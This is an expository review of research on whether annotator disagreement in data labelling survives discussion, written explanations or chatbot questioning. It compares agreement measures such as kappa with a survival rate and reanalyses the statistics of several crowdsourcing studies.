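# Whether annotator disagreement dissolves under deliberation, explanation or added information

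## What annotators disagree about, and how surviving disagreement is measured

Data annotation means attaching labels or scores to items such as sentences, photographs or medical scans. An annotator, or rater, might mark a comment as toxic or acceptable, grade an essay, or record whether an X-ray looks abnormal. Annotators follow a written guideline on when each label applies. Projects commonly give the same item to several annotators, who often choose different labels.

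In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) gave small groups of online workers real Amazon reviews that had split earlier annotators, and let them argue about whether the reviews were sarcastic. Suppose a shopper gives an umbrella five stars and writes that it kept her dry for nearly four minutes. One annotator calls the review sarcastic because four minutes is no achievement for an umbrella. Another calls it sincere because the shopper might have been out in a hurricane. If they still disagree after discussing it, the review may have no single correct label, but it is also possible that one annotator is wrong or failed to pass on something that would have changed the other's mind.

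A disputed item is one that annotators labeled differently while working independently. Deliberation is an exchange of reasons about such an item, spoken or written. Surviving disagreement is the disagreement that remains after deliberation or another intervention, such as an explanation or extra information.

Many annotation teams add an adjudication stage, in which raters review disputed items until they converge or a third party decides. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. Several believed that some of their items were ambiguous, but they still needed one label per item for the next stage of work. Harvey and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found managers treating low agreement as annotator error and refusing to pay large numbers of workers. That is a poor response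 if the guideline caused the disagreement.

### Where disagreements come from

Some disagreements are slips. An annotator gets tired, or skims a review for keywords, sees "perfect" and marks it as positive without reading the rest. The researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly described good-faith errors like these. But whether a label counts as an error depends on the guideline. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024), a study of how annotators label names in text, gives the example of Edeka, a German supermarket chain. In a sentence about someone going to Edeka, the name could be labelled as a place or an organisation. The study's assessors counted a dispute over this as annotator error in Bavarian data, but the rejected label would have been acceptable under some versions of the English guideline.

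In other cases the annotators lack context. A comment may contain a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that its targets now use themselves. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out that whether such a comment is hate speech depends on who wrote it. Annotators often can't know this, so they have to guess, and their guesses may differ. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) describes raters who let a comment pass because they imagine it as a reply to something toxic, while others judge the same comment without imagining a context.

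A vague category produces disputes that look similar but need a different remedy. In "Berlin decided", an annotator can label Berlin as a location or as an organisation, since the city's name stands for a government. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from image labelling, whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". A sentence in the guideline would settle either question, but no guideline could reveal who wrote the comment with the slur. Harvey and colleagues reserve "ambiguity" for instructions that leave the label open and "impossibility" for data that do.

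Contradictory evidence can also cause disagreement. In the umbrella review, the five stars suggest sincerity, but the four minutes suggest sarcasm. Both annotators have seen everything on the page but weigh it differently.

Sometimes annotators disagree because one knows more than the other. An annotator who has never heard of Feucht, a small town in Bavaria, may not recognise the word as a place name. A colleague who knows the town should be able to settle the disagreement with a single remark.

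Finally, annotators may hold different standards or values. Two people can read the same insult, understand the guideline in the same way, and still have different thresholds for calling it offensive. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports evidence that moral values influence such judgments more than geographic or cultural background does. It also describes work in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. This second case is hard to classify because the community members may have different values or may just understand the language better.

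Each of these sources, on its own, should respond differently to intervention. Slips should disappear on a second look, and gaps in expertise should close once the person who knows speaks up. Discussion cannot supply context that no participant has, and differences in values might survive every intervention. Real items mix these sources, which makes the effect of an intervention harder to predict. Xu and Jurgens observe that the same text can be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another, so the problem often lies in how well the labels fit the text.

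### Kappa and the survival rate

The obvious measure of agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, can be very misleading when one label is rare. Newman and Kohn, in *Reliability and Measurement Error*, imagine two radiologists who each call 5 of 200 X-rays abnormal but never pick the same ones. They agree on 190 of the 200, or 95%, even though they disagree about every X-ray that either calls abnormal.

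The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement. For the radiologists, p_e is 0.025 × 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.975, or about 0.951. This is slightly higher than the observed 0.95, so kappa is just below zero.

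Suppose two raters label 100 comments as toxic or acceptable and differ on 20, so p_o is 0.80. If each uses the two labels about equally often, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. They then discuss the disputed comments and agree on 12 of them. They now agree on 92 comments, and kappa rises to 0.42/0.50, or 0.84. On a popular scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, based on little more than their own opinion, the raters have moved from "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement.

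But eight of the 20 disputes remain, so the survival rate, meaning the share of initially disputed items on which annotators still differ after the intervention, is 40%. The two figures are compatible because kappa covers all 100 comments, including the 80 that were never disputed, while the survival rate covers only the 20 that were. Kappa can therefore be high even when no dispute is settled. If A and B had differed on only four comments and settled none of them, kappa would be 0.92 and the survival rate 100%. The survival rate is the better measure of whether disagreement dissolves, and a study that reports only kappa before and after omits it.

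Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC) are also common measures. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, like kappa, but works for any number of raters and tolerates missing labels. The ICC is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the things rated rather than between raters. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark explain in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that researchers can compute the ICC for "agreement" or for "consistency", and that the consistency version leaves out the variance due to some raters scoring higher than others overall. If rater A gives every essay exactly one point less than rater B, their consistency is perfect. The agreement version is therefore better for studying stable differences between raters.

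Kappa can also indicate how well inspection alone reveals why people disagree. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had two postdoctoral researchers classify items from four language tasks as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks. The assessors in *Different Tastes of Entities* agreed more, with a kappa of about 0.62 on 50 items, but they were sorting disputes over names into more concrete causes, such as a change in the guideline. Since experts often cannot agree on the kind of dispute by looking at an item, there is good reason to test how the disagreement responds to deliberation, explanation or added information.

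### Random and systematic survivors

The disagreement over the eight comments that A and B could not settle might be due to chance, with A harsher on some and B on others. Or it might be systematic, with a stable direction that can be predicted from who the rater is or which group the rater belongs to.

Suppose A chose the stricter label, "toxic", in all eight. If each comment were equally likely to fall either way, the probability of all eight pointing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)^8, or a little under 1%, so chance is a poor explanation. (The factor of two covers the equally striking case in which B chose "toxic" all eight times. This is a two-sided sign test.) The probability of a split at least as uneven as seven to one is 7%, and most researchers would hesitate to rule out chance at that level. Studies with only a handful of surviving disagreements can therefore detect only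 very lopsided patterns.

The sign test also treats the comments as independent, so if all eight contain the same insult, it counts one disagreement between A and B eight times. And it can't detect patterns that cancel out. If A is reliably harsher on slurs and B on threats, the totals may balance even though every dispute was predictable.

A one-sided result also doesn't show that discussion removed the random disputes and left the systematic ones, because the disputes may already have leaned one way. If A had been the stricter rater in 14 of the original 20 disputes, and discussion settled 12 of the 20 at random, A would be the stricter rater in all eight remaining disputes about 2% of the time. That is still unlikely, but the starting imbalance accounts for part of the result. A careful study reports the direction of the disputes both before and after the discussion.

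*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a simple model that helps separate the two kinds of disagreement. It represents annotator i's intended reading of item j as μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where μ_j is a reading common to the annotators and δ_ij is that annotator's departure from it. A separate term, ε_ijt, represents passing deviations on a particular occasion t, such as a lapse of attention. Differences in either δ or ε can make two labels differ, but only differences in δ can produce systematic disagreement, and only if they follow some pattern across items. There is some evidence of such patterns in practice. In one language dataset, VariErr, the annotators use the available labels in noticeably different proportions, according to *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026).

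The ε's are also large. From each of their four tasks, Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 items that earlier annotators had disagreed on, and had crowdworkers label them twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen people completed both rounds of all four tasks. On average, they repeated their own earlier label 74.2% of the time, which is not much more often than different people matched each other (66.7%). On items like these, much of what looks like a difference between two people also appears when one person labels the same item again two weeks later.

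Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use both kinds of agreement to distinguish subjective items from ambiguous or difficult ones. They reasoned that an item is probably subjective if annotators disagree with one another but each sticks to her own label, and probably ambiguous or difficult if they also disagree with themselves. However, the postdocs' classifications had no significant relation to either kind of agreement. The postdocs agreed so little with each other that this result may reflect poor classifications more than a flaw in the idea, but it is hard to be sure with 16 annotators.

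### What a good test needs

In a good test of whether disagreement dissolves, annotators first label the items independently. If they can see one another's answers from the start, some will adopt the majority's answer, and the disagreements they would have had won't be counted.

Raters should give their final labels privately. In an open vote after a discussion, a rater who is tired of arguing can go along with the group without changing her mind. Researchers who record only the group's joint answer cannot tell her apart from someone who was persuaded.

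Annotators also need the option of answering that an item cannot be resolved. Without it, a rater who comes to think both labels are defensible must still pick one, and may well pick her partner's. Researchers must then decide how to count this answer. Schaekermann and colleagues counted a discussion as resolved only if everyone converged on one of the two original labels, so a group that unanimously chose "irresolvable" would still count as unresolved.

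The requirement that researchers most easily neglect is a control group that labels the items again without discussion. Figures from Abercrombie and colleagues show why it matters. When annotators judged whether a text was offensive or not, they repeated their earlier label 74.4% of the time. If two such annotators disagree about an item and each relabels it without talking to the other, they will now agree if exactly one of them switches, since there are only two labels. Assuming that they switch independently, this happens 2 × 0.744 × 0.256 of the time, or about 38%, so the survival rate would be about 62% without any deliberation.

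If the same rate held for A and B, seven or eight of their 20 disputes would vanish on a silent second look, and kappa would rise from 0.60 to about 0.75. Part of this gain is illusory, because some of the 80 undisputed comments would have become disputes if they had been reopened too. By this estimate, discussion accounts only for the further drop in survival from 62% to 40%. The correction should be smaller when annotators return after an hour instead of two weeks, because earlier studies reviewed by Abercrombie and colleagues found that people become less consistent as the interval grows. Measuring how much smaller requires a control group. Schaekermann and colleagues included two small groups that reconsidered without discussion, but compared them with the discussion groups only on accuracy, not on how many disputes ended.

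Accuracy is separate from agreement, since annotators may converge on a mistake, for instance by applying the same flawed assumption. To check for this, researchers need ground truth, a label that they treat as correct on some authority independent of the annotators under study. They rarely have ground truth for every item and, as Harvey and colleagues remark, would not have needed annotators if they did.

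### Two views of what survives

On the single-label view, a disputed item has one correct label, whether or not anyone has found it. Surviving disagreement therefore reflects someone's error or missing information.

On the plural-label view, some items have no single correct label, so competent, fully informed raters may keep disagreeing about them.

Fleisig and colleagues say machine learning has long sought one underlying label per item, usually by majority vote or averaging. They use "perspectivist" for the more recent approach, which treats variation among annotators as information. The choice of words can favour one side. Plank, in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing labels cannot all be right.

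People who build datasets today hold both views. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, standardised tests for harmful behaviour in AI systems. Some saw low agreement between raters as an obstacle to overcome. One of them, who works on mental health, had put expert annotators through large group discussions and several rounds of labelling to raise agreement. Another developer held that safety is subjective and that a good benchmark should cover the whole range of perspectives.

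## Live discussion between annotators

Before 2018, researchers who had crowdworkers argue about labels mostly wanted more correct answers, and assumed that every dispute had one. Schaekermann and colleagues wanted to know which disputes could be resolved through discussion, so they let workers answer that a case was irresolvable.

### The experiment

They recruited 316 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them two kinds of item. For the sarcasm task, they used the 40 shortest Amazon reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two. They gave workers no definition of sarcasm.

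For the relation task, workers decided whether a sentence expressed that a named person had lived, or died, in a named place. One sentence reported that Litvinenko died of polonium poisoning at his home in London, and workers had to decide whether it expressed that he had lived in London. They had an official definition from the guidelines of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets. The 40 sentences came from an earlier experiment, *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016). Under its version of the guideline, annotators could assume that a national official has lived in the country, but not that people have lived where they work.

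The experiment ran in four stages that started an hour apart. In the first, workers labelled ten items alone, highlighted the words that had decided their labels, and guessed whether other people would agree. The software then formed groups of three, with one dissenter per disputed item. In the second stage, each member had to post at least one comment in a group chat explaining their label. In the third, members read the chat, posted at least one more comment, and privately chose a final label, which could be "irresolvable". In the fourth, they saw one another's final answers and were asked why the dispute had or hadn't ended.

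Workers with few disputes got extra items to label during the chat stages, so that they couldn't save themselves work by guessing the popular answer at the start.

Some workers dropped out. Of 418 groups, the researchers kept 308: 206 with all three members and 102 with one worker left on each side. They discarded groups that had lost their dissenter, since these had no disagreement left to study. If a dissenter quit in frustration after the first chat, the results would therefore omit that disagreement instead of counting it as unresolved, but only about 4% of workers left at that point.

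The pay gave workers a reason to agree. They earned $1 for each 15-minute stage and were promised another 50 cents for every dispute in which all group members chose the correct expert answer (which could be "irresolvable"). A worker who couldn't persuade her partners could earn the bonus only by switching to their answer, even if she voted in private. Few items had an expert answer, so the researchers ended up paying the bonus to every group that agreed on one of the two original labels.

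### How many groups agreed

Schaekermann and colleagues don't report what share of groups converged on one of the two original labels in the sarcasm task or the relations task, so readers can't work out a survival rate for either from their paper.

Another of their tests gives a partial answer for the two tasks combined. They tested whether groups of three settled on the majority's label about half the time, and reported a chi-square statistic of 0.60 for 136 groups. With the usual continuity correction, that statistic means the majority's label prevailed in either 63 or 73 groups (46% or 54%). The other groups either stayed unresolved or adopted the dissenter's label, so disagreement survived in at most 54% of the 136 groups. It is unclear why the test covers only 136 groups when 206 had three members. But even if none of the other 70 had reached agreement, the majority would have prevailed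 in at least 31% of the 206.

Some of this agreement would have happened without any talking. If annotators repeated their own labels at the rate Abercrombie and colleagues' did, two who disagreed would come to agree about 38% of the time after each relabelled the item in silence. Groups of three would be less likely to reach agreement this way. Suppose each member switches independently with probability s. The group becomes unanimous if only the dissenter switches, with probability s(1 − s)², or if only the other two switch, with probability s²(1 − s). These add up to s(1 − s), half the pair's probability of 2s(1 − s).

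With s at 0.256, 19% of groups would become unanimous, and 14% would do so on the majority's label. The real figure was at least 31%. These workers also had about two hours to change their minds, not two weeks, so the figure expected without discussion should probably be lower still. Something about the group stage resolved disagreements that a second look alone would not have.

That could be persuasion or deference. The researchers took the roughly even result as evidence that their design discouraged groupthink, by which they mean blindly following the majority. The evidence is weak because the comparison counts deadlocks together with wins for the dissenter. If the majority won in 50% of groups, the dissenter won in 5%, and 45% stayed deadlocked, the result would still look even, although dissenters gave way ten times as often as they prevailed.

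### Which disputes ended

Schaekermann and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how much each of several factors multiplied the odds of agreement, with the other factors held fixed. Three of the factors were each the share of group members who, after the discussion, blamed the dispute on a particular cause.

| Factor | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds of resolution multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
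| All members, instead of none, call the case subjective | −2.16 (0.83) | 0.12 |
| All members, instead of none, blame a fuzzy definition | −1.45 (0.53) | 0.23 |
| All members, instead of none, blame contradictory evidence | −1.48 (0.65) | 0.23 |
| Members write equal amounts, instead of one writing nearly everything | −1.49 (0.67) | 0.23 |
| Two against one, instead of one against one | −0.67 (0.33) | 0.51 |
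| Sarcasm task, instead of relation task | +0.61 (0.36), not significant | 1.84 |

If a three-person group has a 50% chance of agreeing when no member calls the case subjective, the model's estimate falls to about 33% when one member does and to about 10% when all three do.

This is weak evidence that subjective items resist discussion, because workers named the cause of their disagreement after two rounds of argument, when they had a fair idea of how things had gone. Someone who has failed to convince two strangers that a review is sarcastic has an obvious reason to decide that sarcasm is a matter of taste. So workers may have called items subjective because they had failed to agree on them. The researchers had also asked workers before the discussion what disagreements they expected, and those answers would have made a cleaner predictor.

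They were surprised that agreement was less likely when a lone dissenter faced two opponents, and suggested that three people have more trouble coordinating than two. But a drop is expected even without discussion, because three people have to give the same answer instead of two. If people relabelled silently, switching at random at the rate above, going from a pair to a group of three would multiply the odds of agreement by 0.38, a larger drop than the one they found.

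Groups whose members wrote similar amounts agreed less often than groups in which one person did most of the writing. The researchers also modelled which resolved relation disputes ended at the correct label, and equal participation lowered those odds too. Perhaps the person doing most of the writing often understood the rule. Others may also have given in to the most talkative person, but that alone would not explain why uneven discussions ended correctly more often. The estimate for correct labels is very imprecise (−3.43, standard error 1.73), so this is only a suggestion.

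### Why sarcasm was no harder to settle

Schaekermann and colleagues expected sarcasm disputes to be harder to resolve because only the relation task came with a definition. Workers seemed to agree, as some in the relation task said the definition had resolved their dispute, and some in the sarcasm task complained that they had none. But in the regression, sarcasm disputes were, if anything, more likely to be resolved, though the difference could be due to chance.

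However, the model holds the reported causes fixed, which removes part of what might make sarcasm hard. Workers cited fuzzy definitions more often on sarcasm than on relations (43% against 28%), and contradictory evidence too (23% against 11%). Adding these causes back, using the coefficients in the table, lowers sarcasm's advantage from 0.61 to roughly 0.2, which is close to zero but still not the disadvantage the researchers expected.

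The two tasks also differed little in how often annotators answered "irresolvable". *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2018 data and counted 43 changes to "irresolvable" in the sarcasm task and 61 in the relation task, about 3% of all labels in each.

One possible explanation is that many sarcasm disputes arose because a reader had missed a joke, which they can see once someone points it out. One worker reported realising on rereading that "the whole review is a joke". The relation task was also less objective than it sounds, since only 25 of its 40 sentences had a ground-truth label. Both sets consisted of hand-picked difficult items, so the comparison is weak evidence about sarcasm and relations in general.

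Before the chat, workers predicted whether others would agree with them. Their predictions were somewhat better than chance in the relation task, with an accuracy of 61% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, but no better than chance in the sarcasm task. Many workers evidently entered the chat unaware that their own reading was open to question, so a single comment from someone else could tell them something new.

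### Whether discussion improved the labels

For the 25 relation sentences with ground truth, Schaekermann and colleagues could check whether workers moved towards the correct label. They scored each worker with F1, which combines the share of the relations she marked that were correct and the share of the real relations she found. Workers who had discussed their disputes scored significantly higher than workers did on their first attempt. They also scored higher than two comparison groups, one that reconsidered without new information and one that saw who had agreed and disagreed but couldn't talk. Neither comparison group scored detectably higher than workers did on their first attempt.

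The most important comparison is with the group that saw the votes. If workers had only been following the majority, showing them the votes should have had much the same effect as letting them talk. It apparently didn't, which supports the view that the reasons given in discussion had some effect.

But that group had only 26 people, and the group that reconsidered without information had 24, compared with 316 in the main experiment. Samples this small would easily miss a modest improvement. The researchers also left "irresolvable" answers out of the scores, so a worker would improve her score by changing a wrong label to "irresolvable". They couldn't run this check on sarcasm because it had no ground truth.

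These findings all concern novices paid about $6 an hour. Schaekermann later studied deliberation among medical professionals in a doctoral thesis, *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*.

### Disputes that persist despite an official answer

A dispute that persists after discussion can still have a correct answer. All the questions in *MicroTalk* had official answers, yet many workers kept their own answers after being given the opposing argument.

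Drapeau and colleagues showed each worker one written argument for the opposite answer and let her reconsider, without any discussion between workers. Workers changed their answer 20% of the time when another worker had written the argument, and 46% of the time when the researchers had. So even after reading a careful argument from people who knew the guideline well, workers kept their answer more than half the time.

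Arguments helped on average. Workers who had to justify their answers and then read a counter-argument were right 71% of the time, compared with 59% for workers who only answered. But in an early prototype, almost as many people switched to a wrong answer after reading a bad argument as switched to the correct one after reading a good argument. With more independent votes instead of arguments, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and on some of these questions most people made the same mistake.

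*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single written argument with a live chat between two people who disagreed. Workers could then chat with another partner who held an opposing answer, so one person with a good argument could gradually convert a majority. On relation questions much like those in *MicroTalk*, individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for workers who read one written argument. The researchers also coded why people changed their minds. In the relation task, 79% of changes happened because an argument convinced the worker, 18% because the worker learned something about the rules, and only 3% because the two came to agree on what a term in the question meant.

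Their other task, adapted from the word game Codenames, shows how completely discussion can resolve disagreement under good conditions. The player gets a list of words and must pick the one that relates to a positive clue but to none of the negative clues. With "suit" and "tie" as positive clues and "corporation" and "speed" as negative ones, the answer is "card", because cards come in suits. "Business" and "knot" also fit the positive clues, but "business" is too close to "corporation" and a knot is a unit of speed. Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues checked with expert testers that each question had one best answer.

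Accuracy rose from 66.7% before discussion to 98.8% after it, which for 12 people answering seven questions each means that wrong labels fell from 28 to one. In the word task, a player who has overlooked a meaning of a word only needs to hear it and can then check that it works. In the relation task, she has to accept a rule that may conflict with her ordinary sense of what it means to live somewhere. Workers in either task could end a chat by declaring that no agreement was possible, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often they did.

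Judgments without an official answer seem to move much less. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate how similar two words are and how toxic a comment is, and targeted discussion at the items with the most disagreement. Among the most uncertain tenth of cases, disagreement fell by 22.2% for word similarity and 11.2% for toxicity. Most of the disagreement clearly remained, though these figures measure how much it shrank rather than the share of disagreements that survived. They may also slightly overstate the effect of discussion, because items chosen for their extreme scores tend to look less extreme when measured again.

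### A chatbot in place of other annotators

In all of these experiments, annotators received other people's answers and reasons. Khadar and colleagues used the same 80 items as the 2018 experiment, but had each annotator discuss her labels only with a chatbot. The chatbot was built on Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model from 2024. It was instructed to ask Socratic questions about the annotator's reasoning, stay neutral, and use no outside knowledge.

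The 133 participants each labelled one review for sarcasm and one sentence for a relation. They discussed each item in a separate chat, sending at least two messages, and then labelled it again, with "not sure" as an extra option. They never learned what anyone else had answered. Excluding the few who ended at "not sure", 31 of 130 relation labels changed (23.85%), but only 8 of 130 sarcasm labels did (6.15%).

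In the 2018 data the order was reversed, with 7.63% of relation labels and 11.44% of sarcasm labels changing. The difference between the studies is significant for relations but not for sarcasm (p = 0.066). A chatbot that had no information about the other annotators appears to have led people to change relation labels three times as often as real people did.

The comparison isn't fair, as Khadar and colleagues partly acknowledge. Every label in their study went through a chat, but the 2018 figures include labels that nobody discussed because too few people disagreed. The 308 groups in the 2018 analysis had 822 members, while Khadar and colleagues' data contain about 3,300 labels. If around a quarter of those labels were discussed, and only discussed labels changed, the rates among them would be about 30% for relations and 45% for sarcasm. This estimate is very rough, since the two counts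 may not cover the same groups. The discussed labels were also the contested ones, which are presumably easier to change. Still, the estimate undermines the claim that the chatbot changed relation labels more often than peers did, and it would widen the gap for sarcasm.

### What the chatbot changed

On the relation sentences with ground truth, accuracy rose from 53.52% (38 of 71 labels correct) to 64.79% (46 of 71). In the 2018 data, it rose from 47.16% to 48.86%, but these figures again include labels that annotators did not discuss.

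The annotators' judgment may not have improved, even though their accuracy rose after they talked to the chatbot. Of the 31 relation labels that changed, 24 went from "expressed" to "not expressed". The correct answer was "not expressed" for 45 of the 71 labels, so always giving that answer would have scored 63%, almost the same as the annotators after their chats. The chatbot also sometimes told people, wrongly, that a sentence must state the relation explicitly, which would push them towards "not expressed" and raise their accuracy.

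The detailed results are evidence against this, though. Before the chats, 25 annotators had wrongly answered "expressed" and 18 had correctly done so. Afterwards, 16 gave that answer wrongly and 17 correctly. If the chats had pushed annotators away from "expressed" whether or not it was correct, the number of correct answers should have fallen further. The numbers are small, but many annotators who changed their answers seem to have had good reason to.

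With no peer to argue with, annotators may have changed their answers for several reasons. Some would probably have done so on any second look, and no group relabelled without the chatbot for comparison. Having to put reasons into words may also help by itself. In *MicroTalk*, workers who had to justify their answers did better even before they read a counter-argument. The chatbot may also have given hints. For example, it asked whether any part of a review could be ironic, and the annotator promptly found an ironic part.

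The same people relabelled both items in one sitting, so a second look alone can't easily explain the contrast between the tasks. More likely, the results differed because only the relation task had a written definition to go back to. The annotators already had the definition and the sentence, and questioning got some of them to apply the definition to the sentence. If so, part of the disagreement over relations arose because people didn't use information they had, and it had little to do with anything only their colleagues knew.

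However, more accurate labels don't necessarily mean fewer disputes. Khadar and colleagues counted changed labels and didn't report how many disputes ended. On sentences where the correct answer was "not expressed", the share of wrong labels fell from 25 in 45 before the chats to 16 in 45 after them, so most labels were now correct but a large minority were still wrong. If that share was the same for every sentence, two annotators picked at random would have disagreed 49% of the time before the chats and 46% after them.

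The sarcasm labels are harder to interpret. Perhaps annotators kept them because they had sound reasons for different readings, as the plural-label view would predict. But the chatbot had no definition of sarcasm to appeal to, and almost any reading of a review can be defended against a few polite questions. Its most common type of message approved the annotator's label, and one participant called it "an echo chamber". The 2018 workers may have changed more sarcasm labels because they heard rival readings from people who believed them, which the chatbot mostly didn't offer. Or they may have felt pressure to agree, which is weaker with a chatbot.

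Annotators were also much more confident after the chats. Across both tasks, the share of labels they marked "very sure" rose from 57.52% to 85.34%, while in the 2018 data it hardly changed. Some of that added confidence was justified for relations. For sarcasm, almost all the labels stayed the same, so people who had disagreed beforehand mostly still disagreed but were now more certain that they were right.

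## Writing and reading explanations

Annotators can exchange reasons without talking to each other if each writes down why she chose a label and others read the explanation later, on their own. This removes some of the pressure to agree that a live chat creates. Researchers can also read the explanations, and sometimes discover that the annotators were disagreeing about something other than what it seemed.

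Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference. In this task, annotators assume that one sentence, the premise, is true and decide whether a second, the hypothesis, is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or possibly either (neutral). *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a premise that an avenue runs less than three blocks to the sea, and a hypothesis that the sea isn't even three blocks away. One annotator chose neutral and explained that the premise doesn't establish where the speaker is. Without that explanation, the label would look like a slip, because entailment seems the obvious answer.

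### What explanations reveal

In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), 48 native English speakers labeled 122 sentence pairs and explained every label they chose. Earlier annotators had split on 110 of the pairs and agreed unanimously on the other 12. Even on those 12, some of the new annotators chose a different label and gave a legitimate reason for it.

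The 1,415 explanations exposed very few slips. Six responses, on three of the pairs, showed that the annotator had misread a sentence, and all six had labels that differed from everyone else's. Jiang and colleagues had selected their workers for quality, though, and people may read more carefully when they know they will have to explain themselves.

Far more often, annotators were answering different questions. One premise reports that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically palatable, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of this stance. Some annotators judged whether his following was large, while others took that for granted and judged whether his stance was the reason for it. Jiang and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in 28 of the 122 pairs. These annotators may not contradict each other,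 and an instruction about which part of the hypothesis to judge might end the dispute.

Agreement can also mislead, because annotators may read a pair differently and still choose the same label. In another pair, the speaker of the premise is sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction, one because the premise is about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues counted 16 cases like this, in about 13% of the pairs.

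The reverse also happens, when two people read a text the same way but apply the labels differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the premise is that an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and the hypothesis is that these hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators gave the same reason for their labels, that the premise doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic, but one chose neutral and the other chose contradiction. The second annotator seems to have treated an unsupported statement as a false one. This annotator needed a reminder of what the labels mean, and more discussion of the premise would not have helped.

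### Asking annotators to review their own reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used explanations to separate errors from legitimate variation. Their four annotators, master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, worked on 500 sentence pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed on.

In the first round, each annotator chose one or more labels for every pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the reasons for each pair, including their own, without names. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label, answering yes, no or "I don't know".

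Weber-Genzel and colleagues then counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still approved of their own reasons. Annotators' opinions of each other's reasons did not affect this decision.

In one example, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two of the four annotators chose neutral because the premise gives a low price but no maximum, and all four approved of both their reasons. One chose entailment, but her reason only repeated the $5 figure, and everyone rejected it, including her. The other chose contradiction because the premise mentions 5 or 6 cents, not $5. She rejected this reason when she saw it again, although two of her colleagues found it convincing. Entailment and contradiction therefore both count as errors, which leaves neutral as the only label.

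| | Before review | After authors' review | After colleagues' review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels, summed over the 500 pairs | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Labels per pair | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels (about 15%) were errors. Most of the variation remained. If every pair started with at least one label, there were 378 extra labels, and at least 249 of them (66%) were left after the authors' review. This is the closest figure these totals allow to a survival rate, which would count disputed pairs instead of labels.

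The last column uses a different test, which accepts a reason if at least two of the other three annotators approve of it. Agreement rises further, but much of that rise is built into the test, since removing the labels that most colleagues reject is bound to increase agreement among the rest. The authors' own review is less circular, but annotators only withdrew labels and didn't choose new ones, so alpha could rise without anyone adopting a colleague's answer. No annotator reviewed her own reasons alone, so some of the withdrawals may also have had nothing to do with colleagues' arguments.

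Some disputes ended without anyone giving up a label. In one premise, Tommy brings a picture down with terrific force "on his head", and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his head. Three annotators chose entailment, and one of them also chose neutral because the head might belong to someone else. The other two read this reason and approved of it, but they still approved of their own reasons for entailment.

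The plural-label view predicts this outcome for an ambiguous sentence. But the annotators only judged whether a reason made sense for a label, which is a weaker test than whether the label is correct. A defender of the single-label view could also reply that neutral is the only right answer because the premise leaves open whose head it was.

### Whether self-rejection is a good test of error

If annotators decide what counts as an error in their own work, nobody can accuse the researchers of imposing a reading, but the number of errors then depends on how self-critical the annotators are.

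*From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalyzes these data with a statistical model that separates the annotator's influence on self-rejection from the sentence pair's. The results suggest that self-rejection depends heavily on the annotator. In the model, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of her own reasons. An annotator one standard deviation more self-critical rejects about 21%, and one equally far in the other direction rejects about 2%. Moving one standard deviation across sentence pairs raises the rate only from 7.4% to 7.8%. The same weak label could therefore count as an error if one annotator wrote it and as legitimate variation if another did. The size of the annotator effect is uncertain because there were only four annotators, but it is hard to dismiss.

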